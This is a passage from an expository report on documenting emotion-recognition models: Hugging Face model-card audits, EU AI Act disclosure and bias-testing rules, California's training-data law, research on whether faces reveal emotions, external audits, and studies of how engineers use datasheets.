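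Some gaps in the documentation will probably never be filled. When Vaz and colleagues checked, 24 of the 64 datasets that only one survey mentioned were no longer reachable online. All nine of the most frequently mentioned datasets were still reachable.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

A model inherits these problems from its training data, and a reader can trace them only if the model's documentation names the data. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied every public model card they could find on Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 43% of the 74,970 models had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the undocumented models had few users.

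The team used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. The results cover models of all kinds, and most of the best-known ones at the time were text models or image generators.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

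The "training" section of a model card often contains only technical settings, with no information about the people in the dataset. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found that 32.7% of the sections, or about a quarter of all cards, discussed the training data. Many of the sentences about the data covered the dataset's size or steps such as converting text to lower case.

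Performance figures appeared in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, and usually covered the whole test set without separate results for any group. Only 8.1% of the sections on a model's uses included warnings about misuse. The average card was 191 words long, shorter than many individual answers in a good datasheet.

A neglected section might get filled if software can write it automatically. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text that matched a template from the software used to build the model. The software could measure its own emissions, so it wrote the section without effort from the developer. It could also copy the name of a training dataset into the card, but it couldn't report who the annotators were unless the dataset's creators had recorded that in a form software can read.

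Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase for the models with new cards. Forty minutes would be enough to write a card for an emotion model only if someone had already documented the people in the training data.

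Other studies reach different conclusions about how complete the cards are, largely because they cover different models and measure different things. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) rated documentation on 22 questions based on Mitchell and colleagues' framework. Companies' own cards had the highest average score on 11 questions, and cards on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had the highest on eight. Hugging Face cards rarely answered the questions about ethics. Popular models on Hugging Face had no better documentation than less popular ones, which seems to conflict with the table above. The difference may come from how each team separated popular models from less popular ones, since Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 models with all the rest.

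*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, whereas Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in 15.4% of the cards they studied. The figures may differ because a small sample can easily contain more of the well-documented models, and because a card can mention a metric without having an evaluation section. About 60% of the 100 cards listed out-of-scope uses. For emotion models, the more useful finding is probably that many cards mentioned bias and limitations but few described them in any depth.

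*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) is the largest recent count, covering about 97,940 models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The study found a named training dataset for 39.4% of the models and stated technical limitations for 16.7%. The second figure is almost the same as the 17.4% from 2022. The methods differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend, but it doesn't suggest much progress.

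The 2026 study also reports that no model had information on intended use, ethical considerations or metrics. These zeros can't be taken literally, because Liang and colleagues had found such information in thousands of cards. The extraction tool probably didn't recognise it. An organisation that used the same tool to check an emotion model could wrongly conclude that the developer had never stated what the model was for.

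Combining these figures with the dataset audit gives a rough estimate of how often a reader could start from a model and find any information on the ethnicity of the people recorded or the annotators. If 39% of emotion models name a training dataset, and 41% of those datasets have some published information on the ethnicity of the people recorded, a reader could find that information for about 16% of models. For annotators, the figure would be about 4%. The true figures could be higher, because developers of popular models write better cards, or lower, because those developers may prefer web datasets, which have less published information.

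### Documentation of one emotion model

Banerjee and colleagues made a real effort to document their training data. They built a facial-expression classifier small enough to run on a phone, mainly for use in therapy for autistic children. They trained it on 57,884 images from a dozen datasets and compiled a table describing the people in most of those datasets.

| Question | What the paper reports |
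|---|---|
| Who are the people in the training data? | Number of people, ethnicity and share of women for most laboratory datasets, usually with ages; no details for FER2013, ExpW and FePh |
| How many are children? | 59 in one dataset, 80 in another, and a small part of a third |
| Are any of them autistic? | Not reported |
| Who labelled the training images? | Not reported |
| Who are the people in the test data? | Children aged 2 to 8, with charts of their age, gender and ethnicity |
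| How well does the model work? | 65.1% accuracy, averaged across emotions |
| Does it work equally well for each group? | Not reported |

The table of training data may describe only a minority of the images. The ages and ethnicities of the people in the FER2013 images and the about 1,600 ExpW images are unknown. If the team used all of FER2013, these images made up about 65% of the training set.

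The documented children were also older than the children in the test. Gaya-Morey and colleagues give the age ranges of the two main children's datasets as 6 to 16 and 10 to 17. The classifier was meant to help children young enough to benefit from early therapy, and the test set included children as young as two. Any training images of toddlers must have come from the datasets with missing or incomplete age information.

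Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that children were heavily underrepresented and that the training data had few or no people of African or South Asian descent. They broke down their results by difficulty, reporting 79.5% accuracy on faces that adults had found easier to recognise. They didn't break down the results by age, gender or ethnicity, although they had charted all three for the children in the test set and probably had the information to do so.

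## What the law requires to be disclosed

Banerjee and colleagues left out results by age, gender and ethnicity, which no law required them to publish. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require much more documentation from a company that starts selling a similar classifier there after 2 December 2027. Authorities can see the technical documentation, which covers much of what belongs in a datasheet. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, gets instructions for use, which resemble a model card. The exposed person, whose emotions the system infers, is told only that the system is operating. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name.

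### The legal definition

The AI Act defines an emotion-recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data, such as a facial image, produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The data needn't reveal who the person is.

The definition includes intentions, so it covers some systems that few engineers would call emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of police body cameras that analyse posture, gait and faces to assess whether someone is likely to fight. The draft also includes a smartwatch that infers moods from heart rate and shows them only to the wearer.

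The legal definition of emotion recognition relies on biometric data, so it excludes written text. It covers software that infers anger from the pitch and volume of a caller's voice, but not software that infers it from typed messages. It would probably also exclude a system that reads only a transcript of the call, even though words can reveal more than the voice does, as they did in the BAH dataset. Under the Commission's draft, AI companions likewise count as emotion-recognition systems only if their makers intend them to infer emotions from something like a voice or video call.

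Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a camera that detects a drowsy driver isn't an emotion-recognition system. Neither is software that only detects a visible expression, and the Commission gives the example of a broadcaster counting how often its newsreaders smile. The smile detector in Mitchell and colleagues' sample card would presumably be excluded for the same reason, unless a company sold the same network as a happiness detector. The legal category depends on the purpose the provider states, so the intended-use section of a model card is also evidence of which rules apply. Renaming the output doesn't always change the category, though, because the Commission treats detecting an "angry attitude" as detecting anger.

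These examples come from a draft that the Commission published in May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's final guidelines on notices, from July 2026, refer readers to the high-risk guidelines for a detailed explanation of the definition, so deployers had to start giving notices while that explanation was still a draft.

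### The ban in workplaces and education

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists this among nine banned practices. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so that it does not cover general monitoring of stress. On that interpretation, an employer in the EU could not run the office cameras used to record WELD as a wellbeing programme, regardless of what staff had signed. The guidelines also extend the ban to job applicants.

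The ban depends on whose emotions the system infers. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its employees' voices.

Outside these two settings, the AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and allows it subject to conditions. Providers of some other high-risk systems can claim an exemption if the system does only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural one, and doesn't profile anyone. Providers of emotion-recognition systems probably can't, because the Commission's July guidelines describe all such systems as high-risk unless they are prohibited.

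### When each rule applies

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. It didn't postpone the duty to notify people exposed to an emotion-recognition system.

| Rule | Applies from | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
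| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 | Covered |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 | Covered |
| Notice to exposed persons (Article 50(3)) | 2 August 2026 | Covered |
| Data rules, technical documentation and instructions for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly; systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

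Until December 2027, a shopper has a right to know that a shop is using emotion recognition, but the AI Act doesn't entitle the shop to know how well the system works on different groups of shoppers.

The exemption in the last row could last much longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards with no additional duties, as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches an emotion-recognition system in November 2027 might therefore never have to compile its documentation. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether retraining the same network on new faces counts as a significant change. If retraining does count, a provider could avoid the documentation by not retraining an old model, even one trained on a poorly documented dataset such as FER2013.

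### What the authority sees

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must compile technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV of the AI Act. The annex, as published by the European Commission, calls for "datasheets describing the training methodologies and techniques and the training data sets used". These must cover where the data came from, its scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. But the annex doesn't define "datasheet", a term it shares with Gebru and colleagues, or refer to their 50 questions, so two providers could submit very different datasheets. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for this documentation that build on earlier work on datasheets and model cards.

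Annex IV also requires the provider to describe the test data and the metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and to supply dated and signed test reports. The provider must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

The documentation also has to show that the system complies with Article 10, which sets rules for training, validation and test data. The provider must account for the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. A laboratory can find that purpose in its consent forms. For AffectNet, the original purpose is the reason someone put each photograph online, and the dataset's creators had no record of it.

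The provider must also state its assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This matters more for emotion data than for most other data. A provider that trained its model on annotators' labels but sells it as a way to find out what customers feel is assuming that perceived emotion matches felt emotion. It would have to state that assumption, and an inspector who knew of El-Tawil and colleagues' results could ask for evidence.

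The datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10 sets no numerical threshold. Providers could reasonably present the evidence using the similarity measure that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues proposed in *DSAP*, because the dataset is compared with the people on whom the system will be used, not with an equal split between groups. The measure ignores emotion labels, so a table of those labels by group would help providers meet their separate duty to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

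Finally, the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a record of the collection context. A provider that trained a system for hospital waiting rooms on CAER's television clips would have to explain why actors in scripted scenes were suitable. That would be hard without knowing which shows the clips came from and what the annotators had seen and heard.

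Neither Annex IV nor Article 10 specifically covers who the annotators were, what they were paid or how often they agreed. An inspector might obtain some of this as part of the labelling procedure, but a provider could describe that procedure as "three annotators per image, majority vote" without giving any of these details.

Providers that use other people's datasets may not know the answers either. Under the amended Act, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. The Act doesn't explicitly list datasets here, and the duty doesn't apply to those who release tools or components publicly under a free and open-source licence. The creators of a free emotion dataset are therefore unlikely to be required to give a provider this information.

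The European Union lets small companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and has extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies. *Orrick's EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit. A start-up selling emotion recognition would probably qualify for the simplified form, even though its errors are as serious as a larger company's.

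### Who inspects the documentation

The main readers of these documents are market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documents through these authorities when they need them for their work.

An outside inspector may also read the documentation before the system goes on sale. The provider of a stand-alone high-risk system usually checks its own compliance. For biometric systems, including emotion recognition, the provider can do this only if it has followed official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must have a notified body check its compliance. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out inspections.

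The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. If this doesn't change by December 2027 and the Commission issues no specifications of its own, every new emotion-recognition system will need an outside inspection. Legislators have prepared for such inspections by giving emotion recognition its own code, AIB 0203, in the list that inspection bodies use to apply for approval.

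### What the deployer gets

Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure that accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could put people's health, safety or rights at risk. If the provider knew that the system failed on people who are talking, a deployer could expect the instructions to warn about using it on them.

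The provider must include performance for specific groups and information about the training and test data only "when appropriate". Annex IV has no such qualification for accuracy by group. An authority could therefore have a table showing that a system works badly on older women, while a care home that bought the system has no such table. Results in tests of facial analysis have varied so much by age and ethnicity that group results seem appropriate for almost any emotion-recognition system, but the provider makes the first decision about whether to include them.

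Article 13 also doesn't specify how to calculate those results. Without stating anything false, a provider could count only the faces that its detector found. This method made NISL2020 look far better on African-American people.

Public bodies, and companies that provide public services, must use this information to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed. A hospital trust could do this properly only if the instructions included results for patients like its own.

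### What the exposed person learns

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people that an emotion-recognition system is operating. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice needn't state the reason for using the system, the emotions it detects, the provider or the error rate. However, data protection law separately requires deployers to disclose the purposes for which they process personal data.

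The guidelines are stricter about delivery. People must receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the system, and it must be easy to notice and understand, including for children and disabled people. A sentence buried in the terms of use or several menus deep doesn't count. Deployers can choose between text, icons and speech. In one example, players learn from a pop-up before a computer game starts that the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

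Here are two invented notices for a shop:

| Probably sufficient under Article 50(3) | More useful to a shopper |
|---|---|
| "Cameras in this shop use software to recognise emotions." | "Cameras at the tills use software to guess whether you look annoyed. It is wrong about one customer in three, and more often for people over 60. Ask at the desk to pay at a till without a camera." |

The shop could write the second notice only if its supplier had provided results by age, and Article 13 might not require the supplier to do so. Article 50(3) also does not give the shopper a right to use another till.

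The duty to give notice applies to later analysis of recordings as well as to live analysis. Complying is difficult for a company that decides to run emotion recognition on last year's customer calls, because the guidelines don't explain how to reach the callers. Police can use emotion recognition without giving notice if the rules on police powers permit it, subject to safeguards. For other transparency duties in Article 50, they need a law that explicitly authorises use without disclosure.

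A deployer that gives no notice can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum would be €30 million for a retail chain with a turnover of €1 billion, and €60,000 for a shop with a turnover of €2 million. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authority. The Commission warns that giving notice doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

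From December 2027, a deployer that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people will have to tell them so, and anyone significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These additional rights would help someone denied a service because software had classed them as aggressive, but not a shopper whose face only contributed to a chart of customer moods.

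None of these rights belong to people simply because they were recorded. Someone whose photograph is in a training set isn't exposed to the finished system unless a deployer also uses it on them. They have to rely on data protection law, which is difficult if they don't know they are in the dataset.

### What becomes public

Providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database and upload the instructions for use. The database is public, except for a section on systems used in policing, migration and border control. For commercial emotion-recognition systems, the instructions may therefore become the closest equivalent to a compulsory public model card.

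The table below matches fields in model cards and datasheets with the closest rule in the AI Act. "No" means that no rule specifically requires the information to be public, though a provider can publish it voluntarily.

| Field | Closest rule | Who gets it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card: intended use | Article 13, Annex IV | Authority, deployer | Yes |
| Card: metrics and overall accuracy | Article 13, Annex IV | Authority, deployer | Yes |
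| Card: results by group | Annex IV; Article 13 "when appropriate" | Authority, sometimes deployer | Only if in the instructions |
| Card: test data | Annex IV; Article 13 "when appropriate" | Authority, sometimes deployer | Only if in the instructions |
| Datasheet: origin and original purpose of the data | Article 10, Annex IV | Authority | No |
| Datasheet: who the recorded people are | Article 10, Annex IV | Authority | No |
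| Datasheet: collection context | Article 10 | Authority | No |
| Datasheet: labelling procedure and what the labels measure | Article 10, Annex IV | Authority | No |
| Datasheet: who the annotators were and how well they agreed | None | Nobody | No |
| Datasheet: consent and withdrawal | None; data protection law applies | Recorded person, in part | No |
| Datasheet: maintenance | None for the dataset; Annex IV covers monitoring of the system | Authority, in part | No |
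| No equivalent field | Article 50(3) | Exposed person | Where the system is used |

The public can thus learn more about the finished model than about the people in its training data. Full datasheets might reveal trade secrets or help someone identify participants, which is a reason to disclose less about the data. But publishing the number of participants in each age band, or stating that annotators supplied the labels, would rarely do either.

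### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider can report results by ethnicity or disability only if it has that information about the people in its test data. EU data protection law treats both as special categories of personal data and generally prohibits processing them without a specific justification. Age and gender aren't special categories, so providers can compare results by age and gender under the ordinary rules.

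The new Article 4a permits providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar provision in Article 10 and extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. A clinic could rely on this permission to check whether a system it had bought misjudged patients with facial paralysis. The article already applies, more than a year before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare.

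The user of the data must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security and privacy measures, such as pseudonyms, protect it.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
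5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

The first condition could matter a great deal for emotion recognition, because companies can now generate faces of any apparent age and ethnicity. A provider could answer that a generated face doesn't express an emotion anyone felt, so testing on it can't show whether a system misreads real people. That answer is weaker if the provider only claims that the system predicts how a face looks to others.

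The fourth and fifth conditions protect the people in the data, but they conflict with Mitchell and colleagues' advice to make some test data public. A provider relying on Article 4a can publish its error rates by ethnicity but not the ethnic labels behind them. Once it deletes those labels, it can't repeat the test on a retrained model. A provider can avoid this problem by asking participants for explicit consent to such testing, since consent is a separate legal justification. That favours datasets recorded with volunteers over datasets collected from the web.

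The AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. A provider could probably use the exception to guess ethnicity in a properly licensed set of photographs with a classifier such as FairFace. But the guesses might well count as sensitive data too, so this isn't an easy way around the conditions.

According to Orrick's summary, the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. This is true for the deployers and other providers that Article 4a newly covers, but providers of high-risk systems will still have to look for bias under Article 10.

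### California's law and the IEEE standard

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, the collection period, and whether the data includes personal information. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

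These summaries are public, whereas the EU's datasheets go to authorities. But the law covers only systems that generate content such as text or images. A vision-language model that describes a face in words would probably be covered, and a conventional classifier that picks one of eight emotions would not. Developers also don't have to describe the people in the data or the annotators. A developer could answer several of the questions with "Photographs of faces with emotion labels, collected from 2014 to 2016, containing personal information", and a buyer would learn very little about whose faces they were.

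IEEE 7014, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2024, is a standard on the ethics of "emulated empathy". It covers technology that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. This includes systems that don't use biometric data, such as a chatbot that infers sadness from typed messages, which the EU's definition excludes. The law doesn't require companies to follow the standard, but a hospital or school could make compliance a condition of purchase and ask for the supporting documents in the contract.

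## What documentation cannot establish

Suppose a supplier gives a hospital a complete model card, a complete datasheet and error rates for every group of patients, as their contract requires. When the emotion-recognition system labels a patient "afraid", the hospital still can't tell from these documents whether the patient feels fear. It also has to trust that the supplier described the system honestly and that its own staff will read the description.

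### Whether a face reveals an emotion

Documentation can show how well a system reproduces its labels, but it takes psychological research to establish whether those labels match what people feel. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), five researchers with different theories of emotion reviewed more than 1,000 studies. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, how often people making that face feel that emotion, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations.

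"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak and variable to support inferring someone's emotion from facial movements alone. Lisa Feldman Barrett, its lead author, said people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

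A system can detect facial expressions perfectly and still be poor at detecting emotion, as an invented example shows. Suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time when not. In 10,000 moments there would be 150 angry scowls and 475 other scowls. Software that detected every scowl and called it anger would be right 24% of the time, and would miss 70% of the anger. If annotators had also labelled every scowl "anger", the model card could truthfully report 100% accuracy.

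The review also criticised the usual evidence that people recognise emotions in faces. In many studies, participants match a posed face to a word from a short list, and they agree less when they supply their own words. AffectNet's annotators also chose from a list. Culture also affects how people interpret faces. In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues showed Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western participants usually call fear. The islanders tended to see anger or a threat.

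### Researchers who find more regularity

Part of the dispute is about how strong the link between an emotion and its predicted facial expression must be to count as reliable. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of six emotions. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, and a full or partial one about 23%, so the paper concluded that the link was unreliable. *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* (Witkower, Rule and Tracy, 2023) replied that the same results show a genuine association. Both conclusions can be correct, because an association can be well established across thousands of people and still be a poor basis for judging one of them.

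Other researchers think that laboratory studies miss regularities in everyday life. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. It found that 16 kinds of expression tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and that about 70% of this pattern held across 12 world regions.

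That is good evidence that expressions aren't random, but weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The network was also trained on labels from annotators who were all English speakers in India, so it applied one group's reading of faces to the whole world.

El-Tawil and colleagues showed in 2026 that the problem affects speech as well as faces. They found an exception in the high valence scores when speakers discussed something very personal, which is a reason to keep testing specific situations instead of assuming that the gap is always the same.

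### What a card can do about validity

Some uses don't require knowing what a person feels. A politician rehearsing a speech may want to know how angry they look, and for that an annotator's impression is the right label. A card can support this use by describing the output accurately, for example as "the word that most annotators would choose for this face". It can also exclude uses that depend on felt emotion, as the smile detector's card does, and report any test of the output against people's own accounts of what they felt.

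In the ethics sheet, Mohammad defends a wider range of uses by comparing emotion recognition to machine translation, which can be useful even though the machine doesn't understand language. People also infer one another's emotions imperfectly and manage to live together. But no one can check an inferred feeling the way a bilingual reader can check a translation. Mohammad concedes that emotions are more private and complex than translation or web search, and that people can't fully determine even their own emotions.

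Self-reports are an imperfect check on what people felt, and adding fields to a card won't change that. A developer who wants to claim that a system detects fear needs a new study, conducted in the setting where the system will be used, with more than one kind of evidence about what the people recorded felt. The card can summarise such a study but can't replace it. A careful definition in the card also won't inform a nurse on a hospital ward whose screen shows only the word "fear".

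### Checking a card that the developer wrote

Even a well-defined claim may be false. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They doubted that anyone could, at least in the near term, standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, intentional or not. They therefore recommended other checks alongside cards, including third-party audits, attempts by outsiders to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

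The DREAMS card describes an independent test set, but the tool's example code doesn't have one. The error may well have been accidental, and a reader could discover it only because the code was public. The best argument for cards that nobody has verified is that they contain specific claims readers can check. If the card had given only an accuracy figure, there would have been no description of the test set to compare with the code.

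Public test sets let outsiders repeat a measurement. But developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on it. If a vision-language model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include the test photographs. Repeating a test also confirms only that the model's outputs match the labels, which may reflect stereotypes the annotators shared.

An external audit can work without the developer's cooperation. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through emotion software from Face++ and Microsoft. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even after Rhue adjusted for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Rhue compared faces with similar smiles, so the audit didn't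 require knowing what any player felt.

Audits can also change products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested three companies' gender classifiers after a published audit had found that they did badly on darker-skinned women. The classifiers' error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The three companies may have improved partly by preparing for a known test, but the contrast suggests that public exposure had an effect.

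Outside audits also have limits. Rhue's test could show that two products treated similar smiles differently, but not whether the cause was the training images, the annotators or some other part of the software. To find the cause, an auditor needs internal records. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that a company with poor records will struggle to show an auditor that its processes are sound. Documentation and audits therefore work better together.

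### When developers merge, relabel and fine-tune

An accurate datasheet can also stop applying when the data is later changed. A developer who merges four emotion datasets has to combine four sets of labels into one, and "anger" may have come from a search phrase in one dataset, an actor's instructions in another and an annotator in the other two. If the merged file has a single column called "emotion", a user can't tell how each label was produced. The four original datasheets may still be online and accurate about their own datasets, but none of them describes the merged one.

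Merging can also put the same photograph in both the training data and the test data, because two web-collected datasets may each contain it. And if someone withdraws from one of the original datasets, its creators may not know that the merged copy exists. A developer can reduce these problems by storing the source dataset, its version, the original image number and the original label with every image. This is easy to do during the merge, but the information is often impossible to recover a year later.

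In 2016, a team at Microsoft had ten crowdworkers relabel each face in FER2013 and released the results as FER+. The new labels show how far annotators disagreed, which the originals didn't. But the faces are the same, so whatever was unknown about the people in FER2013 remained unknown in FER+, including whether anyone had asked for their consent. If a card lists only "FER2013", the reader can't tell which set of labels the model learned from.

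A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model on a smaller emotion dataset can document that stage fully but may never have had access to details of the original training data. Mitchell and colleagues' card for the smile detector has this gap, because it lists CelebA but not the data used earlier to train the network in face recognition.

A network pretrained mostly on young faces may represent old faces poorly, whatever the emotion dataset contains. Winecoff and Bogen warn that safeguards in a general-purpose model may stop working after fine-tuning, and advise developers to run their own tests of safety, fairness and privacy. Those tests can reveal errors caused by undisclosed data, but they can't establish whose faces were in it or whether those people agreed to be included.

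Interviews suggest that people inside companies lose track of data too. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied 14 people who worked with datasets at a large technology company. Four had chosen datasets that combined others, and one admitted to sometimes describing one part and sometimes the other. People who received data from another team often couldn't say how it had been collected and trusted that their colleagues had collected it properly. One team had started writing its own datasheets after an earlier model turned out to rely on a dataset of unknown origin.

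### Whether engineers notice more with a datasheet

None of this information helps unless someone reads it. The most direct test is in Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a fictional request from a chain of jewellery shops for software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

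Boyd randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. It disclosed that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people shown might not have consented. Participants then spent about 25 minutes planning the project while thinking aloud. Boyd didn't mention ethics until the end of a follow-up interview.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
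|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet, although three first remarked on its length and put it aside. The one person who didn't read it was the only participant who never mentioned an ethical issue. Four people raised their first ethical issue while reading it. Another joked at first about not caring, but read all of it. This participant said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reaching the answer that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs.

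The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least as large as seven against four would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Everyone without a datasheet found an issue once Boyd asked, so a manager's question might have much the same effect. The experiment also took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when bias in policing was already on many people's minds.

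Four participants suggested replacing the photographs with a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. The only participant who considered stopping the project did not have one, nor did two others who doubted that a face could reveal suspicious behaviour at all. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the purpose of a datasheet, which is to draw attention to faults in the data. An engineer can respond to those faults by finding better data without questioning what the system is for.

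### Whether creators write datasheets well

Boyd wrote the datasheet for that experiment carefully. Heger and colleagues studied how busy employees write their own. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed 14 participants, gave each a 15-page form with the datasheet questions, and interviewed them again about the experience. Only one of the 11 completed forms they analysed had consistently detailed answers. Its author had spent five or six hours on it, while the others reported spending between half an hour and three hours.

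Five participants answered that there were no tasks their dataset should not be used for. One participant objected to speculating about possible effects on the people in the data, and wanted to record only the uses the company had approved. Most participants didn't connect the questions with preventing harm until the researchers prompted them. Participants usually left a question blank when they didn't know the answer, and only one asked a colleague for help.

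Heger and colleagues point out that this wasn't a fair trial of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once, whereas Gebru and colleagues expect creators to adapt the questions and answer them as the work proceeds. Ten participants also chose continually changing data, which the questions weren't designed for. But the participants' explanations would apply to almost any form. One said that "nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork" and that most people glanced at the team's documentation and then arranged a meeting to ask questions.

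A meeting works if the author is in the same building, but it doesn't help a clinic that has bought a model built on a dataset whose creators have since changed jobs. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* cites earlier interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for the teams using them. When the documentation is insufficient and the creators can't be reached, a team has to guess or find another dataset.

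There is less evidence about buyers than about engineers. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposals for documenting AI and found that only eight included empirical evidence to guide their design or show that they worked. They also reviewed 21 empirical studies and found mixed evidence that documentation changes what people do. In one study, a significant proportion of non-technical readers who used documentation to assess a model's risks couldn't identify what the model was for. Such readers would probably also miss the difference between perceived and felt emotion, unless the first line of the card explained it in ordinary words.

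### Whether software should write the cards

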